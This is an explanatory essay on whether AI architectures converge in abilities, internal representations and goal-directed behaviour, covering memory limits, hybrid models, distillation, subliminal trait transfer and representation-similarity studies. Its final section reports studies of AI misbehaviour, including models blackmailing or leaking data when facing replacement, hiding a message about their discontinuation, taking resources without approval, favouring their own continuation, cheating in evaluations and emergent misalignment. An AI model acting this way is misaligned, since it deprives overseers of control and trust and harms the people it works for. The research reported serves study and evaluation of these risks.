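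Each missing bit halves the number of states the memory can hold, so a model whose memory is 10 bits too small can copy at most one string in 1,024. Extra parameters don't help, because training fixed them before the model saw the string. A transformer avoids this limit because its memory grows with the text.

But 15,600 bits is less than two kilobytes. One recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 550,000 numbers of 16 bits each, enough for more than 500,000 arbitrary tokens if the layer could use every bit. Real models have trouble long before the theoretical limit because they don't learn to use the memory they have.

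Jelassi and colleagues illustrated this by training models to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, which take only about 1,400 bits to store. The best fixed-memory models still needed about 100 times as many examples as the transformers. In another test, models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens had to copy longer ones. As the strings got longer, the fixed-memory models' accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy declined gradually.

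The same weakness appears in models trained on ordinary text. Transformers from the Pythia family were much better than Mamba models of similar size at finding a number in a phone book they had just been given, but the Mamba models were better at predicting ordinary text. Which of them is more capable depends on how much weight is given to looking things up, and any single scale of intelligence has the same problem of choosing weights.

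Better training can recover some of the lost ability. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) tested four kinds of fixed-memory layer on words that a model could predict by recalling something at least 512 tokens back. With a changed training method, two of them matched or beat a normally trained transformer, and the other two came close. So part of the gap came from training rather than the size of the memory. But the transformer also improved when trained this way, and it stayed ahead of all four.

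### Two models that differ in one component

To isolate the effect of architecture, Merrill and colleagues modified Olmo 3, an open transformer with about 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI. In their version, Olmo Hybrid, they replaced three quarters of the attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers and kept the pretraining data and procedure nearly the same. Olmo Hybrid reached the same prediction error on web text as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer training tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, with 49% fewer.

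| Test after pretraining | Olmo 3 (transformer) | Olmo Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 |
| Coding | 19.6 | 17.1 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 64.0 | 67.4 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 71.9 | 75.5 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 |

This table gives a realist some support. Replacing most of the layers that connect one token with another changed every score by less than 4 points, and both models scored high or low on the same subjects. The hybrid later moved ahead in all five categories, but by then the two models' data and training settings differed slightly. Its best-known advantage, a 14-point lead on a test with texts of 64,000 tokens, reflects both the change in architecture and a different method of adapting to long texts. When both models used the same method, the lead was 6 points.

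Broad tests can hide differences in particular skills, so Merrill and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on three artificial tasks. The first was to follow swaps among variables, the second was to look up an entry in a long list, and the third combined the two. The combined task resembles a game in which five people each hold a locker number and swap numbers many times, and a player then has to say what is in the locker whose number Alice now holds.

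| Model | Following swaps | Looking up an entry | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | Falls quickly with length | Nearly perfect | Gets worse with length |
| Recurrent (Gated DeltaNet) | Nearly perfect | 68% with 128 entries | Gets worse with length |
| Hybrid | Nearly perfect | Perfect | Nearly perfect |

Guessing would score 50% on the lookup task, so the recurrent model had lost most of the list. Merrill and colleagues proved that neither a pure transformer nor a pure recurrent model can do the combined task at arbitrary lengths, though the proof for the transformer relies on the usual assumption about NC¹. A hybrid can do it because each kind of layer handles the part it is suited to.

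Similar differences appear in ordinary text, but they are small. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compared the two Olmo models one token at a time. When the correct token was a content word, such as a noun, the hybrid gave it about 3.9% more probability on average than the transformer did. For function words, such as "of", the difference was about 2.4%. The advantage almost vanished on repeated phrases, where a model only has to copy. In artificial tests, the hybrid was better at remembering which person had which role, and the transformer was better at closing brackets. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that, inside hybrids, the recurrent layers help determine what to look up and the attention layers find it.

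These results fit a modest form of pluralism. Looking things up and following changes use different mechanisms, and a model that lacks the mechanism for one does badly at it even after plenty of training. But a designer can put both mechanisms in one system, so this doesn't rule out a machine that is good at both.

### Does scale widen the gap?

A small advantage could become decisive as models grow. Researchers study this with scaling laws, which relate a model's loss (its average penalty for wrong predictions under the logarithmic rule) to its size and training data. Merrill and colleagues used a common form:

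loss = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because no model can predict text perfectly. The larger A and B are, the more parameters and data it takes to reduce the rest of the loss. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the loss falls as parameters and data increase.

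The exponents for the transformer, the hybrid and the purely recurrent model were too similar to tell apart. When Merrill and colleagues set them all to 0.22, B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. To make up for this difference, a transformer would need about 1.8 times as much data ((94.9/83.7)<sup>1/0.22</sup>). With equal exponents, this multiple is the same at every scale. The forecasts for very large models are uncertain, though. At 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations of training, the hybrid's predicted loss is 0.04 lower, but within the margin of error the transformer could be slightly better.

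Older recurrent networks fared worse. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and modern transformers of various sizes on the same web text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The gap grew because multiplying the computing power by 100 removed about 35% of a transformer's avoidable loss but only 27% of an LSTM's.

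Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that an early form of transformer had an advantage of about 350-fold over the LSTM at the training budgets of 2023. Those budgets were tens of thousands of times larger than the ones in their experiments, which used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so small errors in the scaling exponents would change the result greatly. They estimate that all algorithmic progress since 2012 amounts to 3,360-fold, but if the gap between the exponents is wrong by a quarter, the figure could be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Their LSTMs also had only one layer, although two-layer versions did worse. Modern recurrent models seem to have much the same exponents as transformers, so the LSTM's problem was probably its particular design and not recurrence in general.

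Most of these differences are in the resources a design needs, such as training data. A developer can get a transformer to match a hybrid by training it on more data, and realists can say that some approximations to a universal process simply need more resources than others. No amount of training removes the memory bound or the limit on following swaps, but a larger memory gets around the first and written reasoning gets around the second. Differences in resources still matter in practice, because a design that needs 100 times as many examples as another to learn a skill may never acquire that skill from the text that exists.

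### Passing abilities from one architecture to another

An ability learned by one architecture might also transfer to another. The usual method is distillation, which trains a student model to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. The student often learns from the teacher's probabilities for the next token, which contain more information than the token itself. If the next word is "cat", and the teacher gave "dog" a 30% chance and "teapot" almost none, the student also learns that "dog" would have been reasonable and "teapot" would not.

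Moudgil and colleagues turned a Pythia transformer into a Mamba-type model without attention. They measured the result by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Direct distillation failed, with a perplexity above 100. They then worked in two stages. First, they trained simple fixed-memory layers to reproduce the outputs of the attention layers in the original transformer, the teacher, and kept its other layers. Then they added Mamba's components and trained the resulting model on ordinary text. This student reached a perplexity of 14.01, against the teacher's 13.86, with about 3% as much training data.

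The student's largest loss was in looking things up, as the memory experiments would suggest. One test, Lambada, asks for the last word of a passage, which appears earlier in the passage about 80% of the time. The teacher got 42% right and the student 33%.

Keeping some attention reduces such losses. In *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026), Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues distilled Llama, Qwen and Olmo transformers into models that combine a modern version of the LSTM with attention to the most recent tokens and the first four. Earlier methods had often preserved a teacher's knowledge but not its ability to solve mathematics problems and write code. Hauzenberger and colleagues trained separate students for different subjects, then averaged their parameters. Their students recovered most of the teachers' performance in many settings and sometimes exceeded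 it. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) reports converting left-to-right models into diffusion models with up to 100 billion parameters and achieving competitive results.

These conversions support one part of the transfer claim, that ability can pass from one system to another. They are weaker evidence that different designs would reach the same abilities independently, because the xLSTM and Mamba-type students inherited many of their teachers' parameters.

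### Traits hidden in numbers

Models can also pass on traits that are invisible in the training data. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After removing any reference to the trait, they fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. The student then also preferred owls, an effect they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model.

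Unlike ordinary distillation, the effect seemed to need a teacher and a student that began as the same model. Cloud and colleagues showed mathematically that if two models start with the same parameters, then under certain conditions a small adjustment that makes the student imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves its parameters in the teacher's direction. This can happen even when the outputs are numbers that have nothing to do with owls. If the student starts with different parameters, the same adjustment may move them in another direction.

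*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to particular patterns inside the models. An instruction to love an animal shifts a teacher model's internal numbers in a certain direction, which slightly changes the sequences it produces. A student trained on those sequences learns a shift in nearly the same direction. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher, the student barely acquired the preference. The direction is largely specific to each model, which would explain why the trait doesn't transfer well between different models.

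Traits can pass between models that do not share a starting point, but the effect is far weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment with many small models. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of the students became more likely to name the chosen animal than any student in a comparison group, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14% did so, which is still more than chance would produce, and the median increase was 2.5 points. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) adds that traits can pass between models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects.

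The advantage of a shared origin was less clear when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But the probabilities can reveal the trait, since a teacher that prefers bears makes the word "bear" slightly more likely in many places. In one test between two sizes of Pythia, the effect almost disappeared when the student could no longer learn from the probabilities of animal names. Hidden traits therefore seem to pass easily between different models mainly when the data contain a clue that any model could use. This matters for predicting conduct because two systems with equal abilities may not acquire the same quirks from the same data.

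### Close relatives

Nearly all the models in these comparisons are closely related. Moudgil and colleagues point out that even transformers and Mamba share the same overall plan, in which layers that mix information between tokens alternate with layers that process each token separately. The two architectures differ mainly in how they do the mixing. Hybrids and the main diffusion models contain attention layers. Pythia and OLMo, which Tang and colleagues count as different architectures, are both transformers. The large hybrids that Merrill and colleagues list use at most 9 billion parameters at a time.

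All the models also learn by predicting text that people wrote. This could explain why they end up with similar abilities, whether or not all intelligence is the same. A better test would be a machine with a very different design that learned mostly from its own experience and still became competent in as many fields as a leading language model. AlphaZero learned from its own games but lacked that breadth. Until someone builds such a machine, the evidence covers only a small part of Bostrom's space of possible minds.

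## Do different models represent the world in the same way?

Similar test scores are only indirect evidence of a common mechanism, but researchers can also look inside models. When a model processes a photograph of a cat, each layer passes the next a list of numbers, called a representation. If models with different architectures and training consistently arranged their representations in the same way, that would support the claim of a common mechanism, because one description of what is inside a capable system would fit many designs.

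Even if different models represented the world in the same way, this would not prove that all intelligence is the same. Models with the same representations could still use them differently, and their representations may match only because the models were trained on similar data.

Systems that behave identically can also differ internally. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) describes a machine that outputs 0 and 1 in turn and pauses when told to stay. It can do this with two internal states or with four, and nobody watching the outputs could tell which. Cifuentes proves that some simple behaviours have implementations that don't match even approximately. Nearly identical behaviour does imply nearly identical structure if each machine is the smallest possible one of a certain mathematical kind, but nobody has shown that large models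 contain such machines.

### Measuring similarity

Two models may represent the same input with different quantities of numbers, so researchers compare how each model arranges a set of inputs rather than comparing the numbers directly. Suppose two tiny models represent each of six words by a single number.

| Model | Cat | Dog | Car | Lorry | Apple | Pear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
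| A | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 5 | 6 |

Neighbour overlap is the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that the two models have in common, averaged over all inputs. With k = 1, the overlap here is 1, the maximum, because in both models cat and dog are each other's nearest neighbours, as are car and lorry, and apple and pear.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole tables of similarities. To fill in the table for model A, we subtract the average position, 5.5, from each word's position and multiply the results for every pair of words. Cat and dog get −5.5 × −4.5 = 24.75, while cat and pear get −5.5 × 5.5 = −30.25. If a and b stand for matching entries in the two models' tables, then:

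CKA = Σ ab / √(Σ a² × Σ b²)

CKA is 1 when one table is a scaled copy of the other. Here it is only 0.26, because in model A vehicles are closer to animals than fruit is, while in model B they are farther away.

CKA can also be high when nearest neighbours differ. If both models put three animals near 0 and three vehicles near 100 but order the members of each group differently, CKA can exceed 0.99 even though no input has the same nearest neighbour in both models.

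### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of objects. In this analogy, images and text are shadows of the same world, and better models recover more of that world from them.

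Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks represented images in similar ways, while the weaker ones varied. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. If a vision model puts two pictures close together, a language model that represents the world in the same way should put their captions close together. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the nearest neighbours of each caption matched those of its picture in the vision models. However, when they compared the ten nearest neighbours, the share in common reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the agreement is weak or is strong but obscured by noise.

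They also give a mathematical argument. Suppose rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of scenes, and 5% of scenes contain both. Chance alone would put them together in 1% of scenes, so they occur together five times as often as expected. A photo album and a diary of the same scenes would both yield this ratio. Certain learning methods place things closer together when the ratio is higher, so they would arrive at the same arrangement from either source. The proof assumes that each record captures everything, but real records don't. For example, a photograph can't fully convey a belief in freedom of speech.

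Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence. One is that models now have to do many tasks, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Another is that larger models are more likely to be able to contain the best representation. The third is a preference for simplicity, which would lead large models to the same simple solution even though they could fit the data in many complicated ways.

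The preference for simplicity may matter most, because models can perform equally well with different representations. Suppose a model predicts the price of a house as 2 × size + 3 × location. If we double its internal number for size and halve the multiplier from 2 to 1, every prediction stays the same, but large and small houses are further apart in the representation. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) describes a solvable mathematical model in which networks can converge perfectly on a shared representation, but it finds that most of the best-performing solutions do not have that representation.

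Something in the training therefore has to lead to the same solution each time. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that in one simple network, two training runs from different random starts end with a CKA below 1 however much data they use. Adding weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, removes this obstacle. But several of the paper's predictions failed in more realistic networks.

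The hypothesis doesn't cover all intelligence, so a pluralist could accept it. Huh and colleagues restrict it to systems that have to do well at many tasks, and they say that a program for predicting protein shapes may share little with one for keeping a car in its lane. They also warn that AI researchers often try to imitate human thinking, which could make models converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

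### Similarity by chance

Some of the evidence for convergence may come from the measures used. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can score higher even when their representations are unrelated. One common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). If the representations of n inputs vary in about d independent directions in both models, randomly pairing one model's representations with the other's gives an average CKA of about d/(n − 1). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.05 for 50 directions and 0.49 for 500. Another measure, neighbour overlap, is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. Its chance level is k/(n − 1) whatever the size of the models, or about 0.01 for the same number of inputs with k = 10.

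Larger models also tend to have more layers, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so deeper models have more opportunities to match by chance.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures. Each time, they recorded the best score among all the layers, and they set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The calibrated score is the part above the threshold:

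calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

An observed score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.3 becomes 0.29, and anything below the threshold becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 afterwards. The correlation between ability and neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but they find little evidence of convergence in the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

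The correction may have removed a real trend. The threshold depends on the layers with the highest chance scores, which may not be the layers that match best. Shi and colleagues found that in the LLaMA family of language models, calibration changed the trend with model size from positive (0.68) to negative (−0.85). When they chose the middle or last layer in advance, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction. The overall arrangement may therefore be converging.

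### Neighbours, distances and fine detail

Neighbour overlap compares only nearby inputs and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA compares all the inputs and uses the distances. To separate these two differences, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that covers all the inputs but ignores exact distances. It is based on each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every input. Two models agree to the extent that their trees link the same pairs of inputs, whatever the lengths of the links.

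All 204 pairs of models agreed more than they would by chance. Agreement on roads rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. then gave less weight to a shared neighbour or road when its length differed between the models.

| Demand for equal distances | Credit if distances differ by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Road score remaining |
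| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild | 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| Moderate | 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| Strict | Almost none | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The strict version gives almost no credit to distances that differ by 10%, which many people would call similar, so the fall to below 6% overstates how different the distances are. The stricter the version, the less similarity rose with model size, which is better evidence that distances are not converging.

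The shared roads are only weak evidence that the models agree about the larger arrangement. The shortest network always includes a road from each town to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the roads the models shared were of this kind. The new measure therefore largely repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1.

Neighbour overlap also depends on how many inputs researchers compare. In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be almost any other car. In a huge one, a vision model may match the photograph to a car in the same pose, while a language model may match the photograph's caption to one that names the same make. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

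Shi and colleagues reply that the test became stricter, because the ten nearest items out of 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024. That is true, but it can't be the whole explanation. In the larger collections, Koepke and colleagues found overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 between pairs of vision models and between pairs of language models. So models trained on the same kind of data agree about fine details, while vision and language models mostly don't. When the researchers counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable.

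The 2026 studies contradict one another less than their titles suggest, because they use different standards for similarity. If two models place every pair of items the same distance apart, each item must also have the same nearest neighbours in both models, but the reverse isn't true. CKA and neighbour overlap measure different things, so a CKA of 0.4 does not mean twice as much agreement as a neighbour overlap of 0.2. The best-supported conclusion is that vision and language models sort the world into similar broad groups but arrange the members of each group differently.

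### Models that have learned nothing

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared the representations of fourteen language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. The models' average similarity to one another, measured by CKA, was 0.612. For untrained versions with random parameters, it was 0.864. Neighbour overlap was also higher without training, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. If similar representations come from learning about the world, untrained models should not have them. Usama and Chang conclude that the models start out alike because transformers share a basic design, and that training makes them less alike.

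*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) found the opposite with one of the two measures. It compared Qwen2 with FLAN-T5, a Google model whose encoder can use later words as well as earlier ones.

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

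Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the strange CKA scores to a few very large numbers that dominate the trained representations. Chance may explain much of the rest. Unrelated models can have a CKA close to 1 when their representations vary in almost as many directions as there are inputs, and the test used only 24 pairs of concepts. Neither study subtracted the chance level from its CKA scores, so 0.864 and 0.612 are poor measures of how much training increases or reduces similarity.

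The conflict over neighbour overlap needs a different explanation, which may be the choice of inputs. An untrained transformer gives each word a random code and blends the codes, so any such model will represent two long problems similarly if they share many words. Usama and Chang used whole problems, while Cárdenas Piepereit used pairs of concepts with dissimilar wording, for which this effect should be much weaker. If this is right, some of the similarity that Usama and Chang measured came from the wording of the problems, and training may have replaced it with similarities in meaning, on which the models agree less.

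### From similar representations to similar abilities

Even trained models with very similar representations may use them differently. Usama and Chang split each model's layers at the point where they could first predict, from the model's internal numbers, whether it would answer correctly. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They compare this to mammals, which have similar early visual systems but use what they see differently.

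The models' representations were more similar on problems that most of the models got wrong (average CKA 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). They were also more similar between pairs of models that gave different answers (0.951) than between pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). Usama and Chang suggest that on hard problems, attention spreads over the whole text instead of settling on the parts most useful to each model, which makes the representations look alike. The differences are small, and the scores are not adjusted for the similarity expected by chance.

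Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang argue that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed must work similarly. If they are right, models may share a mechanism in some domains but not in others, which would count against both the strictest realists and the strictest pluralists.

Models can also become more capable without becoming more similar. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, many of them newer and stronger. Among the newer models, higher scores in science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic no longer came with the predicted increase in similarity to a vision model. The predicted trend partly continued on older tests of language prediction and common sense. The researchers did not also improve the vision models, so vision models as capable as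 the newest language models might still match them better.

A more direct test is to move a representation from one model into another and see whether the second model can use it. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to convert Qwen2's internal state for a question into the form that another model uses. The converted state matched the right question out of 20 in 45% of cases for Phi-3 and 50% for Mistral, compared with 5% for guessing. Conversion from Phi-3 to Mistral also succeeded in 45% of cases, but conversion to FLAN-T5 did no better than guessing.

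Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted converted states into a model while it was writing. With states converted from Qwen2 to Phi-3, Phi-3's text was closest to the right question in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the inserted state came from a different question. The two attempts with Mistral as the receiving model failed in all 30 trials, although the conversions had succeeded. Even the successful trials matched only loosely. For example, a state from a question about the number of wheels on a bicycle led Phi-3 to write about the number of legs on animals.

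Cárdenas Piepereit concludes that this kind of transfer depends on architecture. The experiment alone can't establish that, because the four models also differ in size, training data and training method, and the two failures with Mistral may have come from inserting the state at the wrong layer. But the experiment does show that similar representations are not necessarily interchangeable.

### One world or one internet?

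Shared training data could explain both similar representations and similar abilities. Vision models learn from pictures that people chose to take and post, so their data, like that of language models, is a human record. Koepke and colleagues say the broad agreement they found is to be expected when models train on overlapping internet data. If shared data is the explanation, an intelligence that learned from something else might represent the world very differently.

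*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) traces the agreement to the attributes that things have. If a model represents each thing by adding up patterns for its attributes, such as fruit, yellow and sour for a lemon, then things that share many attributes will be neighbours. Another model may give more weight to colour and less to taste, which would change the distances between things but keep many of the same neighbours. This would explain why neighbour overlap survives calibration better than CKA does.

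Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for tasks such as search, agree more about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement shrinks roughly with the square root of a word's frequency, so it is about half as large for a word that is four times as common. The error in an opinion poll shrinks in the same way as more people are asked. The researchers interpret this as models getting closer to a common truth as they see more examples. But examples of a word show how people use it, so the result fits convergence on human usage just as well as convergence on reality.

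Other evidence suggests that the models are learning which words occur together. Cárdenas Piepereit tested whether models group concepts from the same topic and whether they group synonyms. More of the models formed clear groups for topics than for synonyms, and only Mistral grouped synonyms reliably at every layer tested. Word co-occurrence could explain this difference, because words on one topic often appear in the same text, while synonyms tend to replace each other.

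Still, models can agree without being trained on the same documents. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers connected the first part of a model trained in one language, such as English, to the second part of a model trained in another, such as French, and the combination worked. Shared files also don't easily explain the agreement between vision and language models, since some of the vision models were never trained on text. But the training data still cover similar subjects, because French and English writers describe much the same things, and people photograph much the same things that they write about.

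Measures of similarity can't establish what two matching representations are about. Suppose nearly all the photographs of cows in a collection show them on grass. Two models may group these pictures together because of the cows or because of the grass, and the neighbour overlap will be the same either way. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that such measures can't solve it for the Platonic hypothesis. Researchers would have to change the pictures, for example by putting a cow on a beach, and see how each model's behaviour changes.

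A similar approach could separate the influence of the world from the influence of human records. Researchers could train one model on satellite images and another on readings from weather stations in the same places, so that neither learned from anything a person had written or chosen to photograph. If their representations agreed in fine detail, shared human records could not explain the agreement.

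## Do different models behave alike when their goals are at stake?

Models with similar representations can still act differently. The orthogonality thesis implies that we can't infer a model's final goals from its ability. The instrumental convergence thesis implies that models with different final goals should still tend to protect themselves and gather resources when doing so would help them achieve those goals, and that more capable models should be better at noticing when it would. Tests of current models are mainly relevant to the second of Thorstad's three claims, that a wide range of agents will probably pursue power.

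The evidence from these models is weak, whichever conclusion it supports. They learned from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. A model that resists shutdown may be imitating these stories, without having worked out that survival is useful. Two models may behave alike because they learned from the same websites. Developers also train their models to act in a particular way, usually as a helpful and honest assistant, so a model may accept being replaced only because of this training.

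### The same situation for many models

The best-known comparison came from Anthropic in 2025. Aengus Lynch and colleagues placed 16 models in fictional companies and found that models sometimes used blackmail or leaked confidential information, for instance when the company was about to replace them.

Critics object that researchers adjust such scenarios until the models misbehave. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) describe this problem from experience in *Propensity Inference*. They work mostly at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models. Their first scenarios typically produced no misconduct. Suppose researchers rewrite a scenario 50 times, always with a threat to replace the model, until one version makes it misbehave. If the misbehaviour stops when they remove the threat, that does not establish that the model was protecting itself. They chose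 that version because it happened to work with the threat included, so almost any change might have weakened the effect.

Järviniemi and colleagues also had to adjust their scenarios, but they did so using random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. They then collected 628,653 responses from 23 models in 11 scenarios. In one scenario, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can hide one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. The researchers varied six features that should matter to a strategic agent, such as a conflict between its goals and its employer's, and six others, such as the date or an instruction to act independently.

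The two groups of features explained the models' behaviour about equally well, and the strategic ones did not clearly matter more to the more capable models. A conflict of goals, or an instruction to pursue a particular goal, increased misconduct in 92% of the cases where it had a clear effect, so this tendency is fairly general. But it made little difference whether the misconduct would achieve anything, which is odd if the models were misbehaving as a means to an end. Some models may have missed the clues about whether misconduct would work, which were subtler than those about conflict. Adding irrelevant text to a scenario made Anthropic's models misbehave more and Meta's less.

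Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested models on more ordinary office work. They gave ten models seven tasks, each in eight versions, and ran every version three times, for 1,680 runs in total. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The model can request an extension, but it needs the finance department's approval to take credits from another team. When the researchers blocked the official route, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and wrote that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

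Models took shortcuts of this kind in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash took them in 17.3% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. No other model exceeded 6.5%. Three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the cases, so the figures could be quite different with other tasks.

Models in this study took the shortcut more often when it was useful. They took it in 4 of 210 runs when the official route was open and in 37 of 210 when that route was blocked. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it less often if it no longer helped with the task. Telling them that success was critical had no effect. This is a kind of instrumental reasoning, but the shortcut helped with a task the user had set, so the models didn't need goals of their own to take it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against the user.

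Even in ordinary settings, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of this in only 11 transcripts, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down. In the AISI scenarios, Anthropic's newer models often remarked that they were being tested.

### Arguing for one's own survival

*Instrumental Choices* covers several kinds of instrumental behaviour, while *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) covers only self-preservation. It tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios, each giving benchmark scores for an AI system in use and for a slightly better replacement. Every model decided each case twice, once as the current system and once as the replacement. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which the model recommends keeping the current system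 when it plays that system, but replacing it when it plays the replacement.

The scores are the same both times, so a consistent adviser has a rate of 0%. A model that tossed a coin would have a rate of 25%, but it would also argue against its own side in 25% of cases. Migliarini and colleagues found that models very rarely did this. Thirteen of the 23 models had a rate above 40%. They often warned of switching costs that the scenario hadn't mentioned when they played the current system, then dismissed the same costs when they played the replacement.

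| Model | Graduate-level science score (%) | Self-preservation rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral Nemo | 35.4 | 76.9 |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 85.7 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.6 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.3 | 61.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.4 | 3.5 |

If self-preservation rose with capability, Mistral Nemo should have a much lower rate than Grok, and GPT-5.1 should not be so far below it. The measure's name may also be too strong, because some models may simply favor whichever role they are given. A barrister who argues for whichever client hires her would have a rate of 100%, but that would not show that she feared being replaced.

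AISI found a similar lack of trend in cheating, which nobody had set out to provoke. In its security tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated computer network, and rules limit where it may look. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, for example by searching the internet for the answer, but more capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concludes that a model's training has a large effect on how much it cheats. So the models were alike in that they all sometimes tried to cheat, but a model's capability doesn't help much in predicting how often it will do so.

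### Preferences and habits

A model's choices in a test might reflect stable preferences or depend on the wording of the question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) sampled many preferences from each model and checked whether they were consistent with each other, unlike the preferences about cities in Omohundro's example. They found that larger models had more coherent preferences, and that some models valued themselves above people.

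This fits Omohundro's expectation that capable systems will come to resemble agents with a utility function. It doesn't show that their preferences converge, because two models can each have coherent preferences that oppose the other's. Coherence might also come from imitation, since a larger model can maintain a consistent point of view for longer, whether or not it would act on it. If large models did have the same preferences, their shared training text would be an obvious explanation.

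Training a model on one narrow task can change its behavior in many other areas. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write insecure code, and some of the models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It resembles the transfer of skills between subjects, except that the model carries over a way of behaving.

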